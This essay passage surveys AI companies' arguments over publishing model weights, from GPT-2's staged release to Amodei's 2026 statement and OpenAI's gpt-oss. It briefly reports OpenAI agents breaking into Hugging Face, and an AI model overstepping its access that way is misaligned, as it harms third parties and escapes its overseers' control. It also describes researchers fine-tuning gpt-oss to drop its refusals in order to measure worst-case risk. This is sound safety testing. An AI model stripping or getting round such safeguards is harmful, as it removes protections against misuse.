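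A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that there was reason to worry less, because few people have enough computing power to use the largest models in a way that would threaten China's security, and the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This may be true of threats to the Chinese state, but smaller attacks need much less computing power. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

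## Anthropic, Google and early OpenAI: weights that cannot be recalled

Chinese company leaders have rarely given the danger of misuse as a reason to withhold weights, but some American leaders have done so since 2019. OpenAI gave that reason when it held back GPT-2, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have made related arguments since. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

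1. A sufficiently capable model can help people do grave harm, such as making a biological weapon.
2. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it.
4. Developers should therefore keep the weights of their most capable models private, or publish them only after testing.

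The leaders stress different parts of this argument. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist when it released GPT-4, stressed how capable future models would become. Hassabis says nobody has explained how to stop people from using an open general-purpose model for harm. Amodei says developers cannot withdraw released weights or monitor their use, and he asks for testing rather than a rule keeping weights private.

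Being unable to withdraw a model matters most when its developer is unsure how dangerous it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 10 over a year but carry a 2 per cent chance of enabling harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 20, which outweighs the benefits, so the developer should not publish at once. If three months of testing would catch three-quarters of dangerous models, waiting would reduce the benefits to about 7.5 and the expected harm to 5. Publishing after the test would then be slightly better than never publishing. A closed model needs less caution, because its developer can still correct a mistake after launch.

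If another company is about to publish an equally capable model, most of the harm would happen anyway, and waiting would mainly delay the benefits. The argument for withholding weights therefore depends on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow.

Supporters of open weights mostly accept that nobody can recall them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that these supporters consider this a strength, because no single company can control who uses a model or how. For example, a business running an open model on its own machines would not have lost its model to an order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5. Whether this protection is worth the risk depends largely on what the model can do.

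### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. The company published a paper and a smaller version of the model, about 8 per cent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

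OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. It did not claim it could prevent the technology from spreading. Amodei and Sutskever both co-wrote the announcement. Kai-Fu Lee, who now advises countries to build on open models, commented on a draft.

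In May 2019 OpenAI switched from a single release decision to a staged release. It published a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger versions to selected partners studying the risks. OpenAI thought the 345-million version carried a higher risk of misuse than the small one it had released first, but a much lower risk than the full model. It also thought many other groups could already train something similar. This is reasoning about marginal risk, although OpenAI did not use the term in its announcement.

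A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. OpenAI planned to publish the full model a few months later, but said that malicious use of the August version or a finding by a partner could change the plan. OpenAI could not undo any of the stages, but each let it see how people used a weaker model before it published a stronger one.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text written by three sizes of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for one about half that size. The small difference between the full model and the public version made OpenAI more willing to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist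 positions, which showed that outsiders could use the model for purposes OpenAI opposed. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

OpenAI also published software for detecting GPT-2's writing. It caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI admitted that publishing the detector would also help people learn to evade it.

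The GPT-2 release shows that a company can publish a model in stages and learn from each, but it is weak evidence on whether the caution was necessary. The model was limited, and OpenAI said it could not know of every threat. Other developers had also released larger language models since August, so OpenAI was already losing control over the pace.

### GPT-4 and Sutskever's change of mind

OpenAI was much more secretive about GPT-4 in March 2023. It kept the weights private, and its technical report omitted the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, and the methods used to build the dataset and train the model. In the report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. According to a Verge article excerpted on downes.ca, Sutskever called both reasons "self evident".

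Both reasons could justify keeping the weights private, but they apply differently to the other information OpenAI withheld. A competitor could learn a lot from GPT-4's training method, whereas a criminal who wanted help with a cyberattack would need the trained model. Secrecy about methods improves safety mainly by slowing down other developers, which also helps OpenAI's business.

When The Verge asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He explained that OpenAI expected AGI to become "extremely, unbelievably potent" one day (Fortune, 2023). In a longer version of the quotation on the personal blog timboucher.ca, he concluded that publishing it would make no sense. He also predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

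That prediction has failed so far. Chinese companies publish models close to the frontier, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since moved partly back towards openness. But Sutskever's underlying claim was about how capable models become rather than when, and he explained it better in an April 2023 clip, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*. He thought open release was "a great thing" for models of low capability, but that it would become obviously irresponsible at some point, which he admitted was open to debate. His example was a model that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring technicians and bringing the experiments together.

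The interviewer then asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the main reason. He said the field was in a "competitive phase" and that safety would become the obvious reason later. His candid answer makes the safety explanation for GPT-4's secrecy look secondary. It also shows how a company can adopt a policy for commercial reasons and later keep it for safety reasons without outsiders seeing any change.

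Sutskever also said the best reason he knew for openness was to stop a small number of companies from controlling a very powerful technology. That danger grows as models become more capable, and so does the danger of misuse. A model that could run a laboratory by itself would be reckless to publish, but it would also give enormous power to whoever held it. In the clip he opposes publishing such a model but doesn't explain what would limit its owners' power.

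### Why Google publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini

Google sells access to its leading models, Gemini, and publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Hassabis strongly supports open research in general. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2024, he cited the transformer, the protein-structure model AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast as work that Google had shared with the world.

Hassabis was more cautious about general-purpose models. Unlike a weather model, a model that writes code and answers scientific questions has too many uses for anyone to list. He asked how open-source advocates would stop individuals or "rogue states" from repurposing such a system for harmful ends. He did not know the answer and had not heard a convincing one, so he thought there had to be some balance. In the same interview he said that existing systems were not dangerous but might be within a few years.

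In February 2025 he raised nearly the same question with Axios at the AI summit in Paris. *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (Axios, 2025) quotes him as saying that sharing research clearly speeds up progress. He expected companies to build powerful agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because these would be more useful to business and science. He said they would also be more dangerous "in the wrong hands".

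Hassabis has also suggested that laboratories publish only models about a year behind the frontier. He described Google's release of Gemma in roughly those terms, and the policy explains why Google publishes Gemma's weights but not Gemini's. The delay would give a company time to see how people use and misuse a closed model of similar ability, and give others time to prepare for an open one. But it works as a general safeguard only if every leading developer follows it. By 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the frontier on public tests, so Google's waiting a year limits its own contribution to the risk but does not stop people from getting the same capability sooner from other developers.

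Google's reasons for publishing Gemma resemble Alibaba's for publishing Qwen. In an April 2026 interview summarised in Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis discussed the importance of local models for privacy and security, especially on personal devices and home robots. These uses call for a small model that can run without a connection to Google's servers, and the smallest Gemma 4 models can run offline on a phone. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement also says that developers had asked for a more open licence and that the future of AI needs a "collaborative approach".

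A small model is not necessarily safe, however. Google built Gemma 4 from the research behind Gemini 3, its closed frontier model at the time, and Hassabis called the Gemma 4 models the best open models for their sizes, according to The Next Web (2026). In the April interview he said that distillation lets Google's small, fast models reach 90 to 95 per cent of frontier performance, and that nobody had found a theoretical limit to the technique. If he is right, small open models will keep gaining abilities that once required a large one, and developers will need to test what a model can do instead of assuming it is safe because it is small.

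Google would have a commercial reason to keep Gemini's weights private even if the model were harmless. Hassabis's statements justify caution about the most capable general-purpose models, but they don't show that safety determines which Google models stay closed.

Keeping weights private also protects people only if nobody steals them. When podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised the risk of theft by foreign agents, Hassabis said that DeepMind had its own protections in addition to Google's company-wide ones. He expected laboratories to need stronger measures within three to five years, including air gaps, which physically isolate computers from outside networks. A government that steals a model can remove its safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open model can, and the developer may not find out.

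### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Amodei helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, which has never made an open-weight model one of its main products. On 27 July 2026 Anthropic published his fullest statement on open weights. At the time, American officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Anthropic had also declined to sign an industry letter supporting open weights.

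Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because users pay only for the computing power to run them and because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

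He then described two "nightmare scenarios", which he had also set out six months earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. He calls it "irrelevant" to this fear whether such a government publishes the weights. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

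His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He wrote that open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He said this was equally true of models from any country.

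Because Amodei ranks his fears in this order, open weights are a fairly small part of his case about China. DeepSeek and Moonshot worry him mainly because they suggest what a rival government could build, and they would still worry him if they kept their models private. A reader can reject his view of China and still accept his argument about released weights.

Amodei supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling.
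- **Action against distillation.** It should deter industrial-scale distillation of American models.
- **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The chip controls mainly address Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws, and he concludes from this that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. Liang Wenfeng's complaints about scarce chips suggest that the controls slow Chinese developers down. Critics reply that the controls also push China to build up its own chip industry, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports. If China succeeds, the controls will have slowed its developers for a time but left the United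 States with less influence later.

Amodei says distillation partly undermines the chip controls, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. Many of the companies he accuses of distillation publish their weights, but he objects to distillation by closed developers too. Critics in The Decoder say distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, adds that AI companies have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The settlement makes Amodei's complaint awkward, but it doesn't affect his claim that distillation weakens the chip controls.

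Testing is the measure that addresses misuse directly. Amodei wrote that tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the risk. He cited modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched, as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years.

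Amodei also conceded that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. This is the weakest point in the plan, because an American testing rule would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing an untested model that people anywhere could download. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Chinese scholars have proposed security assessments for frontier models, which makes his hope more plausible, but a Chinese assessment might not test for the same dangers.

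In a 2025 podcast interview, Amodei had argued, like Robin Li of Baidu, that openness brings fewer benefits in AI than in software, because outsiders cannot read and improve weights as they can code. He said he cared whether a competitor's model was good, not whether it was open. In the 2026 statement, he gives open weights more credit and bases his caution on risk. In both, though, he treats a model's capability as more important than whether its weights are public.

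### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration on AI, and other critics think Anthropic's warnings may serve its own interests. They accuse it of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. According to Axios, they argue that rules meant to make AI safer could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models.

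Anthropic has a valuable business to protect. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and businesses were paying premium prices for its models while cheaper open ones were improving. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He also wrote that a ban would not stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A criminal would download the file and ignore the law. This is a good argument against banning business use, and it would be odd for a company that secretly wanted such a ban to publish it.

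But the reply doesn't fully answer Sacks, because rules well short of a ban could also protect Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes the three measures as attempts to regulate what determines how powerful open models can become. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mishcon de Reya points out that a rich laboratory can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team.

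To address the problem of cost, Amodei proposes testing only the most capable models and exempting less capable ones built by start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this "the right structure", but does not think AI laboratories should set the threshold alone.

Even a test that treats open and closed models alike could be harder for open ones to pass. For example, a model might give useful help with making a dangerous virus once someone removes its refusal training. The developer of a closed model might pass the test by showing that its filters block such requests. The developer of an open model could not rely on filters, because anyone running the model could leave them out. It would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or keep the weights private. If the irreversibility argument is right, this extra burden on open developers is justified.

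Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Repeated testing suits closed models better because a developer can withdraw a closed model that fails a later test but cannot withdraw published weights.

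Some evidence suggests that Amodei is sincere. In 2019, before Anthropic existed, he helped explain OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, yet both signed the letter that Anthropic refused to sign, so commercial interest alone does not explain the refusal. Signing would have done Anthropic little harm, and The Decoder reports claims that OpenAI kept lobbying against open weights after signing. Anthropic also joined others in petitioning the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, which could slow Anthropic's own work.

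The Decoder also considers Amodei consistent because he warned about his own models, and it says those warnings helped bring about American restrictions on them. Axios reports, less flatteringly, that the government imposed export controls after Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw. The episode kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, but it is poor evidence that the company welcomes regulation that harms its own interests.

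Mishcon de Reya also objects to Amodei's argument about authoritarian states. The law firm argues that Anthropic's complaint is about which state has powerful AI, since Anthropic sells models to the American government and for defence work. It says this may be sound American policy, but "it is not a safety argument". Amodei would probably answer that a government's laws and aims affect how dangerous its AI is. Anthropic has also resisted some uses by the American government. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

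Mishcon de Reya finds the security argument for closed weights "sound in principle", and stronger as models surpass human experts at attacking computer systems. It doubts that closed weights can do more than delay misuse, because capable attackers can steal a model or train their own. It also questions how well closed developers control their systems, since OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem when its agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

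Delay can still be worthwhile if governments and companies use the time to strengthen their defences. How much Amodei's testing plan would reduce competition depends on where regulators set the threshold and what counts as a pass. When he published his statement, the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

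## OpenAI's partial change of course from 2025

On 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1, a user asked Sam Altman about releasing model weights during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. But he added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that the matter was "not our current highest priority" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

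Another user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. Altman called its model very good and predicted that OpenAI would keep producing better ones, but with "less of a lead" than in earlier years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He did not say that DeepSeek had changed his mind about releasing weights, though the two answers together suggest that it may have.

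Altman had proposed an open model before DeepSeek existed. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he would like to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, a developer of open models, or anyone else did. The email became public in 2026 through the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Altman argued that the release would discourage competitors from releasing similarly capable models and make it harder for newcomers to raise money.

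GPT-3 was already more than two years old, and OpenAI never published the model Altman described. When he said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history", he may therefore have regretted keeping useful technology from people, or letting Meta and DeepSeek win over developers OpenAI could have had.

### From announcement to release

Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that OpenAI would publish an open model in several months. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, gave the political reasons the same day, writing that the country needed a balance between open and closed models for "U.S.-led democratic AI" to prevail over the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that open models would spread democratic principles among developers around the world, while closed models would carry safeguards that prevent misuse and protect America's strategic advantage.

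In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025), Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the software company Databricks, said OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". OpenAI had previously argued that Chinese firms would use its open models to improve their own. Lehane's two claims are compatible if OpenAI publishes weaker models and keeps stronger ones closed, but he didn't say how strong a model could be before OpenAI would keep it closed.

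Rao also said that OpenAI could not release an open model that competed with the ones it sold, so he expected something big but not too big. Such a model could still bring in business that OpenAI was losing because some customers can't use ChatGPT or its API for certain work. Rao's examples were a financial company that won't let customer data leave its own machines and a manufacturer that wants AI inside factory equipment with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought an open model would let OpenAI serve such customers without sending them to another developer, much as Google does with Gemma.

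Altman mocked Meta in the announcement. Meta's Llama licence excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users, and he promised that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like that.

In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely. Altman explained on X that the company needed time for more safety tests, and that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. Amodei makes the same argument about irreversibility, but Altman applied it to a model he wanted to publish, and it led to a delay of weeks.

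OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Both carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so Altman kept his promise not to impose Llama-style restrictions.

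The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model, on OpenAI's main reasoning tests, but was weaker than o3, a larger closed model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 later that month. Both gpt-oss models handle only text, and OpenAI recommended its paid API to developers who needed images or built-in tools.

OpenAI also revealed little about how it trains models. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said before the launch that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components in the models' design. Competitors could download and study the models, but would learn little about the methods behind OpenAI's best systems. DeepSeek had published the memory-saving design that helped make its models cheap.

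### The reasons OpenAI gave

At the launch, Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". He also said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the open models "complementary" to the company's other products.

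OpenAI also says in its announcement that open models help people in emerging markets and small organisations that lack the budget or flexibility to use closed ones. Kai-Fu Lee makes the same argument for Chinese models. The argument is more convincing for gpt-oss-20b than for a very large model like Kimi K3, because many of the people OpenAI mentions could afford a machine that runs gpt-oss-20b.

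The argument about democratic values is harder to assess. Altman does not explain which features of the models are democratic, nor does OpenAI in its announcement, and the licence allows any government to download and fine-tune them. The argument makes more sense as a claim about dependence. If developers in Brazil or Indonesia build on American models, American companies will influence their tools and standards, and Chinese companies will have less chance to do so. This resembles the Chinese argument that openness raises national standing.

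OpenAI did not show that its models were a better foundation than the Chinese ones. At the press briefing, it declined to compare them with DeepSeek or Qwen and said others could run those tests and "make up their own minds".

### The worst-case test

OpenAI's safety case for the release rests largely on one experiment, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of open models had usually measured how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates say little about what an attacker could do, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore trained its own model as it feared an attacker would, and measured what the model could then do.

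Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with several million dollars of computing time that could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. With further training, they tried to make it as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computer systems. They did not publish the altered models.

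Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the model could become, and how much it would add to what people could already download. For the first question, they compared it with o3 and with OpenAI's danger threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what someone might get from a closed model by tricking it.

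For the second question, they compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also included a research tool from the company Perplexity, apparently built on R1, to see how much an open model gains from searching the web.

In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, but did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. It answered long written questions better than the human experts whose scores OpenAI used for comparison, but did not match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points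 better than R1 with web search.

The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable open model in biology, though often by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on the practical-knowledge test and slightly ahead of R1 on one test of laboratory procedures. On another such test, a new one written by OpenAI, it clearly beat the other open models. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, as released and without web search, on most tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

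The results in cybersecurity were less worrying. The researchers used competition puzzles in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program. Extra training raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. They also tested the models on five simulated networks that an attacker can only break into through a long series of steps. Every model, including o3, failed on all five unless it received hints.

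Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, not gaps in the model's knowledge of hacking. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if it could make 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to try that often, but an attacker on a live network would risk discovery.

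These results support a rule that a company may publish a model if it stays below the danger threshold even after hostile fine-tuning and adds little to what existing open models can do. Wallace and colleagues do not state this as a formal rule. They write that the results "contributed to" the decision, and leave the final judgement to OpenAI's wider review process. But the first condition does seem to have mattered. OpenAI had already started treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology, whereas gpt-oss stayed below that threshold.

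### How far the test can be trusted

OpenAI wanted to release the model it was testing, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution. But three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI says it adopted many of their recommendations. It also published enough detail for critics to see the weaknesses, many of which Wallace and colleagues list. Their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They had removed some hazardous material from the original training data, and someone could put it back. Most of the biology tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, rather than the ability to carry out attacks.

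OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible with Chinese models that it had not fine-tuned in the same way. With the same fine-tuning, R1 or Kimi K2 would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less risk by comparison.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI measured what its researchers could get from the model in August 2025, but the weights will remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Better fine-tuning methods and agent software will let people do more with the same weights in later years. The test therefore had to allow for methods not yet invented, which no test can do with much confidence.

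Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on marginal risk. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. If ten developers take turns, the best open model ends up 30 points higher, although no release added more than 3. They therefore want companies to consider the absolute level as well. They expect that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that continuing to publish safely will require new ways to stop people from fine-tuning models for harm.

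### Warnings and endorsements in 2026

By July 2026, Chinese developers had published models much stronger than gpt-oss, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in warning Washington about powerful open weights. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI regarded open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. The company did not explain what the framework would require. The spokesperson said progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and that the United States needed to evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get the most powerful tools to people defending computer systems.

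That last aim does not require open weights. After its agents broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI invited other defenders to apply for "trusted access" to its models (Fortune, 2026). Such a scheme gives security teams a strong model and still lets OpenAI cut off anyone who misuses it. But OpenAI also decides who counts as a defender, and a company that needs help urgently may not have applied in advance.

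Brockman sounded friendlier to Chinese models when reporters asked him on 23 July about a possible American ban. He said that it was important to democratise AI and that having more models was good, but he did not say that he opposed a ban. Semafor reports that he also described the dispute over distillation as ultimately a technical question. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train another model. If these defences work well, OpenAI has less need for a law against distillation.

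The sharpest criticism of open weights came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026 he told Axios that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures and work on frontier policy and internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). On 17 July, shortly after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end in "full AI communism". He meant that the state would end up providing AI as a public good, like digital infrastructure, according to his remarks quoted in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*. He called this future a "dystopian hellscape".

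Ball and OpenAI both said that his comments did not represent the company's official positions. The comments still matter because his job is to help shape those positions.

In the same debate, Ball gave the economic argument behind the slogan. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that he thought open models were about as good as closed ones at spreading AI, but slowed its improvement by discouraging investment. Suppose a company spends $10 billion training a model and earns an extra $1 billion a month until someone else matches it. If its lead lasts a year, it makes $2 billion. If a free model catches up after four months, it loses $6 billion and may not find investors for its next model.

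The arithmetic is right, but it depends on customers leaving as soon as an open model catches up. Some will stay for better service, for security guarantees or because their software already works with the older model. Closed competitors also shorten a company's lead and threaten its income. In the summer of 2026, a year and a half after R1 had shown how quickly a free model could follow, investors still valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each. Ball's argument may prove right later, particularly if the gap shrinks further, but it also describes a threat to his employer's profits.

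Ball had also predicted that the Trump administration would decide "their best strategy" was to make Chinese models legally risky to use. David Sacks asked whether this was a plan for regulatory capture. Ball replied that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

A week after Ball's post, OpenAI was not among the 25 companies and groups that first signed the industry letter supporting open weights. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) interpreted its absence as a sign of its interests, since OpenAI would gain if Washington blocked Moonshot. Altman wrote the same day that he was "glad to see this" and wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models. OpenAI signed within a day or so, and TechRadar's *OpenAI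 quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported its signature on 25 July.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) asks policymakers not to restrict open models too early but does not oblige any company to publish one, so signing it committed OpenAI to very little. It also leaves room for action against unlawful copying, so OpenAI could still object to Chinese distillation. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests another motive for signing. OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and a government that can ban Chinese models might also decide which American models companies may sell.

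In the following months, OpenAI mostly released closed products. Its list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes several GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models and an image generator, but no open-weight model (OpenAI). On 17 November it launched a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra (Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*).

### Principle, competition or a constant rule

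The best evidence that Altman's views about openness changed in 2025 is what he said on Reddit. He had no obvious need to criticise his own company in public, and OpenAI later released useful models under a generous licence. But he was speaking for himself, and he admitted that colleagues disagreed. OpenAI could have done everything it has done since without believing that powerful models should be open. It has published models it could spare and described them as an addition to its main business.

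Competition explains the timing much better. OpenAI published no open language model for more than five years, then announced one about two months after R1 and released it while Chinese developers were winning over the people who build with open models. The 2022 email shows that Altman had long thought of open releases partly as a way to hold competitors back. However, Rao did not think OpenAI was mainly reacting to DeepSeek, and the business demand that he and Curran described would have existed anyway. Competition also can't explain why OpenAI delayed the release for safety tests, since the delay gave competitors more time.

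The third possibility is that OpenAI's policy hardly changed. It released GPT-2 in stages as its worries eased, Sutskever approved of sharing models with low capability, Altman proposed releasing a GPT-3-level model when better ones were on the way, and gpt-oss was weaker than o3. In each case, someone at OpenAI was willing to release a model that was not, or no longer, near the limit of what the company could build or control. Lehane's balance between open and closed models also fits this pattern.

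A rule like this determines which models OpenAI may publish, but not when it will publish them. The company kept GPT-3 private long after Meta and others had published better models, when releasing it would have added almost no risk. Most likely, then, caution and commercial interest both keep the best models closed, and competition determines when OpenAI releases a weaker one. If so, Altman's "wrong side of history" remark reflects a real change in how much he valued open releases, but not in what he was willing to release.

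The two conditions behind gpt-oss's release may be harder to satisfy together in future. As Chinese companies publish stronger models, an American model of the same strength adds less risk, so the marginal condition becomes easier to meet, while the absolute condition stays the same. If OpenAI trained an open model that crossed the High threshold after fine-tuning but was no more dangerous than one people could already download from Moonshot, it would meet the marginal condition but not the absolute one. OpenAI has not said which condition would take precedence.

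## Meta, Nvidia and the American case for open weights

OpenAI treats open models as an addition to its main business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, centred his company's AI strategy on them in 2024, switched to a closed model in April 2026, and began publishing weights again four months later. By then hundreds of other companies were also defending open weights, because the US government seemed ready to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

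### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

Zuckerberg gave his fullest early defence of openness on 23 July 2024, in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day, including a version with 405 billion parameters that came close to the best closed models. Zuckerberg compared AI with the operating systems of early high-performance computers. Large companies had each developed their own closed version of Unix, but the open-source system Linux eventually overtook them because anyone could adapt it and it cost less. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones in the same way.

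Mark Zuckerberg openly said that releasing Llama served Meta's interests. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want another company to have similar control over Meta's AI. If many outsiders built on Llama, Meta could benefit from their tools and improvements. He thought Meta would lose little by giving Llama away, because its business did not depend on selling access to models.

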